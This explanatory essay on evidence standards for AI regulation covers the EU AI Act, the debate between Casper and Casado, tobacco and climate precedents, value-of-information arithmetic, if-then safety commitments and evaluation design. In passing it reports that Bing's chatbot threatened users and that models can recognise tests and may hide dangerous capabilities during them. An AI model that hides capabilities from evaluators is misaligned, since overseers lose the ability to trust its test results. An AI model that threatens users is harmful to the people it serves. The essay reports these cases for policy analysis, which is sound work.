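The Commission's original cost figure was for 2025, when the high-risk rules were not yet in force. Nobody can check its accuracy, because the spending it was meant to predict never took place. Legislators also added the duties on general-purpose models later, so the 2021 figures do not include the cost of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

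A test of the 5–15% share would need to include systems that companies have decided are not high-risk. The original Act required providers to register such systems if they were used in high-risk areas but only for narrow or preparatory tasks. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission wanted to drop that requirement to save companies work, but this would also remove one of the few records that outsiders could use to check how companies classify their systems.

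Most of the predictions that researchers have checked concern adoption, and the checks were made with hindsight. The 68 pending predictions are a better test because Le and colleagues recorded them before the end of the current US Congress. But if the measures they cover succeed as rarely as earlier AI bills in Congress, only one or two will become law. That is too few to show whether the system can recognise a bill that will pass, even if nearly all its predictions prove correct.

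## How much evidence to require before acting

Legislators can't wait for proof that an AI rule works, because most of that proof could only come from enforcing the rule. But they can decide how strong the case for a rule must be before they act. Researchers, investors and campaigners have argued about this since 2024 under the heading of "evidence-based AI policy". Nearly all of them favour evidence, but they disagree about what a government should do while it has little, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

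### The case for regulating to get evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a government that demands too much evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks, because the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the problems. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can catch a model insulting an ethnic group more easily than they can detect subtle bias in how it describes people. And much AI research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

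Unprecedented harms are the hardest case because there is no record of them. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke up in 1986. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine successful flights were not enough to rule out a 28% risk of disaster on the tenth.

Their proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce information. They list 15 goals, which fall roughly into four groups:

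| Group | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | Government institutes that study AI risks |
| Basic records | Registration of advanced models; their intended uses and scale; the computing power behind them |
| Risk records | Internal risk assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risk; monitoring after release; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| Outside scrutiny | Access to these documents; courts' power to compare them with other developers' documents; whistleblower protection; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |

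Casper and colleagues give a legal reason for requiring documentation. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opponent can use an engineer's email in court. Without a duty to keep records, a company that investigates a risk can end up worse off than one that doesn't.

They also compared seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. Counting their ratings gives these totals out of 15:

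| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Proposed, in full or in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The American row covers only federal policy, and several states have since passed their own laws. The totals also count written rules regardless of their effect. New York City's hiring law requires the kind of documentation that Casper and colleagues want, yet the public has learned very little about discrimination from it.

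They respond to the complaint that the goals are burdensome by saying that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the goals require. Some also fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones, but they argue that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. The first reply is convincing for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but much less so for small suppliers, because process rules can be expensive too. CEPS, for example, estimates that a new quality management system costs up to €330,000. Most of the 15 goals apply only to the most advanced systems, and the case for them would weaken if legislators extended them to everyone.

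### Common ground among researchers

Twenty scholars set out a similar position in *Science* in July 2025. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview with the lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explains that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials may look for randomised trials, while economic officials also use forecasts. Bommasani and his co-authors want AI policy to help produce evidence faster. They suggest that governments encourage outside testing before release, ask companies to disclose how they reduce risks, and give legal protection to researchers who test models in good faith. They also want better ways to combine findings and establish where experts agree.

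A 2024 proposal by some of the same scholars said that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticised it as too vague and complained that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies. The two groups now recommend many of the same first steps. They differ mainly in emphasis, with the first group more worried about acting on weak evidence and Casper's group more worried about weak evidence being used as an excuse not to act.

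*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harms. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. That example works because physicists had a well-tested theory of what would happen, whereas no theory of that quality supports predictions that an AI system will escape human control.

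### The case for waiting

Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argues that governments should add rules for AI only once researchers understand its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), observes that every new computer system is already subject to rules developed over decades. He argues that rules written too soon may target the wrong problem, protect large companies from competition or weaken security, as requirements for encryption "backdoors" might. On this view, existing law still offers protection in the meantime. *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, also from a16z, argues that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should apply even when the person breaking it uses AI.

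Others stress that the largest risks are speculative. According to Casper and colleagues, members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced models, wrote that there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them.

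A third argument is that people learn about a technology by using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans, finds that faster adoption is generally favoured if regulators learn about harms mainly from real-world use, because problems are discovered sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if it can be reversed later. Delaying adoption can therefore also reduce the evidence available to regulators.

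Casado adds that earlier alarms proved false. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release, but developers have since released far more powerful models, which he says have had minimal effect on security threats. People also expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he knows of no meaningful example. These two cases are fair reasons to discount similar warnings somewhat, but they can't show how often warnings about AI are wrong, because he chose them knowing how they had turned out.

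The Center for AI Policy, a US campaign group, makes the same mistake in the other direction. It argues that people can foresee disasters that have no recent precedent, and cites geologists who expected Mount St. Helens to erupt after more than a century of quiet, but it does not mention predicted disasters that never came. To learn how far to trust such warnings, someone would have to record them all as experts made them and later check which came true. Geologists also had many other eruptions to learn from.

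Casado applies his standard unevenly. He writes that chip export controls have had "limited but likely positive outcomes", although statistical studies have yet to measure whether they held back Chinese AI. His article is also dated. He wrote in December 2024 that discussion of marginal risk was still largely hypothetical. Within six months, as Bommasani and colleagues report, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. This is evidence of a dangerous capability, but not evidence that anyone has used it to cause harm.

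### What tobacco and fossil fuels show

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three unattributed quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and invite the reader to guess the subject of each. One is from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from the 2024 letter against SB 1047 and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

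Bommasani and colleagues set out the history in more detail:

| | Tobacco | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Early evidence | Studies in the 1950s link smoking to lung cancer; one in 1954 finds a 52% higher death rate among smokers | A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute links carbon dioxide to warming and rising seas |
| What companies knew | Their own research confirmed the harm | ExxonMobil's researchers predicted warming with 63–83% accuracy |
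| What they said in public | The science was uncertain | Climate projections were speculative |
| What followed | A mild warning on US packets from 1966; a settlement in 1998 costing over $200 billion in its first 25 years | Lawsuits over deception and damages |

These cases show that companies with a product to protect may ask for more research to delay regulation, even when their own scientists have already answered the question. This is a good reason to require companies to disclose their internal findings and to have an independent party check them.

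A company's request for more evidence is weak evidence about whether an AI risk is real, because a company facing expensive regulation has a motive to make that request whether or not its product is dangerous. Suppose it does so 90% of the time if the risk is real and 85% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so someone who put the risk's probability at 40% should raise it only to 41%. Internal research that contradicts a company's public statements is far more informative. If investigators would find such research in 30% of cases where the risk is real and 2% where it isn't, finding it should raise the probability from 40% to 91%.

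Famous precedents, like famous laws, are a biased sample because disputes over risks that proved small rarely become case studies. Tobacco and climate change also differ in when the harm could be observed. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, researchers could count deaths among large numbers of smokers. Tobacco is therefore a reasonable comparison for AI harms that already have many victims, such as fraud and abusive imagery. Climate change is closer to the catastrophic AI risks because scientists had to predict the damage before they could observe it, but they could base their predictions on established physics.

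Bommasani and colleagues caution that AI companies may have different motives from oil and tobacco companies, and note that many of them have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Casado acknowledged his own bias at a conference, saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?", according to Fortune (2024). His bias is a reason to check his examples, but it doesn't affect whether marginal risk is the right standard.

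Campaigners and researchers who warn about AI also have interests, including funding and influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, distinguishes "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the options a regulator considers, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens them. An issue advocate's submission may be entirely accurate and still mislead, because the advocate chose what to include.

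### Working out what more evidence is worth

Decision theory offers a way to set the bar for acting. Suppose a rule gains G if a risk is real and loses L if it isn't, and p is the probability that it is real. Acting is better than doing nothing if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

p > L / (G + L)

If the rule gains 60 when the risk is real and loses 30 when it isn't, acting is justified once the probability that the risk is real exceeds 30/90, or 33%. For a reporting duty that would gain 10 or lose 1, the threshold is only 1/11, or 9%. This supports Casper and colleagues' view that process rules need less evidence than substantive ones. An official who demands 95% certainty before acting is implying that an unnecessary rule would do 19 times as much harm as a necessary one would do good.

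Clearing the bar does not mean that a government should act at once, because it might do better to find out more first. Suppose the probability that the risk is real is 40%. Then

acting now = 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 30 = 6

If the government could first learn the truth at no cost, it would adopt the rule only if the risk were real:

learning first = 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 0 = 24

The difference of 18 is the value of information, the most the government should be willing to give up to get the answer. That loss may come from delay. If waiting destroys a share d of the benefit, learning first is worth 24 × (1 − d), which is more than 6 as long as d is below 75%. On these figures, waiting looks very attractive.

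However, the calculation assumes that waiting will reveal the truth. Real studies can be wrong, and the government will sometimes adopt an unnecessary rule or reject a necessary one as a result. Here is how the answer changes if a study is right only some of the time, whether or not the risk is real:

| How often the study is right | Value of waiting if delay does no damage | Waiting is better if delay destroys less than |
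|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 75% of the benefit |
| 80% | 15.6 | 50% |
| 60% | 7.2 | 8% |

The government may also wait and learn nothing. Suppose a year's delay reduces the benefit by 20%. If the government learns the truth during that year, waiting is worth 0.4 × 48 = 19.2. If it learns nothing, it faces the same choice with a smaller benefit, and acting is then worth 0.4 × 48 − 0.6 × 30 = 1.2. Waiting is better than acting now only if the chance of learning the truth is above about 27%.

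A rule that produces evidence can therefore be better than either acting now or waiting without one. If the chance of learning the truth without any new rule is 20%, waiting is worth 4.8, less than the 6 from acting now. If a reporting duty that costs 1 raises the chance to 60%, waiting with the duty in force is worth 12 − 1 = 11. This holds only if the duty produces enough information. If it raised the chance only from 20% to 25%, the government would gain 0.9 at a cost of 1.

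### Harms and rules that are hard to reverse

Some harms can't be undone. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, lawmakers can't recall the copies later. Delay might then destroy 90% of a rule's benefit, and waiting even for perfect information would be worth only 2.4, so acting now would be better. If employers can stop using a faulty hiring tool, delay might destroy only 10% of the benefit, and waiting would be worth 21.6.

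Rules can be hard to reverse as well. Companies spend money on compliance that they can't recover, and officials, auditors and large firms may come to have an interest in keeping a rule. If the government can repeal a rule as soon as it learns that the risk isn't real, it loses less than the full 30 by acting early:

| Loss from an unnecessary rule | Value of acting now | Waiting for perfect information is better if delay destroys less than |
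|---|---|---|
| 30 (never repealed) | 6 | 75% of the benefit |
| 20 | 12 | 50% |
| 10 | 18 | 25% |
| 2 | 22.8 | 5% |

Regulators thus have a reason to act sooner when the harm would be irreversible, and a reason to wait when the rule would be. Environmental economists have studied this conflict for decades. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the two as pulling "in opposite directions", and the economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs and inflexible politics often have the larger effect. That finding comes from models of environmental policy and may not hold for AI, where the worst predicted harms are more extreme and companies replace their products within months.

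Economists have begun building similar models for AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning through use, which risks scaling up something dangerous, with learning through waiting, which delays the benefits. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo have shown that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. These results favour intermediate policies over a ban or unrestricted development. They are theoretical, so a government would still need to judge how quickly people are learning about AI's harms and from what sources.

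### If-then commitments

A company or government can decide beforehand what it will do if a danger appears, instead of arguing about whether it will. An if-then commitment states that if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Transformer, an AI policy publication, gives an example from the writer Holden Karnofsky. If a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

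People who disagree about the risk can agree on such a rule. Someone who thinks the capability will never appear expects the rule to cost little more than the testing, and someone who fears it gets protection when it arrives. Setting the rule in advance also saves time. Transformer warns that if legislators start work only once a model has the capability, a law might take another 24 months. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the computing power needed for the same capability would fall by a factor of 3 to 28 in that time, so many more developers could have it.

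Companies have already applied commitments of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out the need for them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, which Google had set below the level it considers critical. A company that must act when it cannot rule out a capability will act earlier, and more often unnecessarily, than one that waits for a test to confirm the capability.

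A developer can also miss a trigger. If a test detects a dangerous capability 70% of the time, at least one of two independent tests will detect it 91% of the time. But Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. If a model hides a capability whenever it recognises a test, both tests may miss it, and the second adds little. Commercial pressure makes missed triggers more likely, and Transformer cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety testing.

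The other weakness is that whoever writes a trigger can rewrite it. A company may do so for a good reason, such as a better test, or because its next model is about to reach the trigger. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's behaviour can therefore weaken a commitment even though the danger has not changed.

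Governments could write the triggers into law, which would make them harder to change, but any mistakes in them would also be harder to correct. Transformer favors a law that requires companies to write commitments and keep them, without dictating the content, because nobody yet knows enough about which capabilities to test for. That would stop a company from ignoring its own policy, but not from writing a weak one. A law could also require companies to publish every change with the reason for it, and to wait, say, 90 days before a weaker version takes effect. The delay would do little harm if the change were an honest correction, and it would prevent a company from lowering its standard the week before a launch.

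### Designing a rule so that it can be evaluated

How much a government learns from a rule depends partly on decisions it makes before the rule takes effect. The Magenta Book, the UK government's guidance on evaluation, advises officials to plan the evaluation while they are still designing the policy. It covers process tracing and qualitative comparative analysis as well as experiments and statistical comparisons, so officials can evaluate a policy even when they have few cases to study. It also advises spending more on evaluating policies that are expensive, risky or new.

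Baseline data are the most urgent, because nobody can collect them after a rule takes effect. Before most of the EU's high-risk rules begin in December 2027, the European Commission could fund tests of a random sample of hiring and credit-scoring systems, then test a similar sample a year later. The first tests would need to start before suppliers begin adapting their products. Officials would have to pay for data before they know which figures will matter, and they may lack the legal power to demand them. If they rely on volunteers, the best-run companies will probably be over-represented.

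Staggering the date when a rule takes effect creates a comparison group. Suppose a country has 400 employers that use hiring software, and half of them, chosen at random, must start audits a year before the rest. If half of the tools would otherwise treat one group of applicants much worse than another, and audits reduce that share to 35%, evaluators would have about an 87% chance of detecting the difference. The method is nearly useless for studying rules on advanced AI developers because there are so few of them. With six developers in each group, the number adopting a practice would have to differ by at least five, such as five in one group and none in the other, to be statistically significant.

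Staggering the rule also leaves some people unprotected for longer. If the audits would prevent 1,000 unfair rejections a year, exempting half the employers for a year allows 500 of them. If comparing the two groups then helps officials make the rule 10% more effective, that prevents 100 more rejections a year and makes up for the delay after five years.

The AI Act's start dates are staggered, though not at random. Its high-risk rules will apply to systems such as hiring software eight months before they apply to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Researchers could compare the two groups during those months, but the markets differ in many other ways, and eight months is a short time.

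Reporting duties supply data on a regular schedule, but they take staff time at companies and regulators. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that under EU law, a requirement must be suitable and necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. If a regulator required detailed reports from only a random fifth of small suppliers each year, their total burden would fall by 80%, while the margin of error would a little more than double. The largest developers are too few to sample, so a regulator would need reports from all of them.

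Independent researchers with access to companies' models and internal records can check what the companies report. This access creates security risks and may expose trade secrets. A regulator could reduce both risks by letting approved researchers work on its own premises, but it would have to pay for the facilities and staff. It should choose the researchers itself, since companies may prefer lenient ones.

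Officials can make an evaluation harder to manipulate by publishing predictions first. For example, they might predict that the share of hiring tools with an impact ratio below 0.8 will fall from 50% to 40% within two years, and state that a fall of less than three percentage points would count as failure. Such predictions take little effort to write but are politically risky, and officials may protect themselves by making ones that are easy to meet. Companies may also concentrate on the published measure and neglect everything else.

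Review clauses set a date for looking at the results. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must also report on several questions by August 2028, evaluate the whole Act by August 2029, and repeat both every four years. The 2028 report must pay particular attention to four topics: regulators' resources, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. None of the four is a measure of harm, although the Commission must take account of effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments.

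The postponement of the high-risk rules has made this schedule less useful. If the dates in Article 112 stand, the first report will be due eight months after most of those rules begin to apply, and on the same day that they begin to apply to AI in regulated products. The 2029 evaluation will have less than two years of data on the earlier rules and one year on those for regulated products. The Commission could still use the early reports to publish baselines and check that the data are usable, though reviews take up staff time.

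A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. It limits the harm an unnecessary rule can do, which strengthens the case for acting early, and it might have ended the American supercomputer controls years sooner. But a useful rule can also lapse because a legislature is deadlocked or an industry has lobbied against renewal. Companies may put off investing in safety if they expect the rule to expire, and an evaluator would then find that the rule had achieved little. To reduce that risk, legislators could let only the substantive limits expire and keep the reporting duties in force, so that researchers could see what happened after the limits ended.
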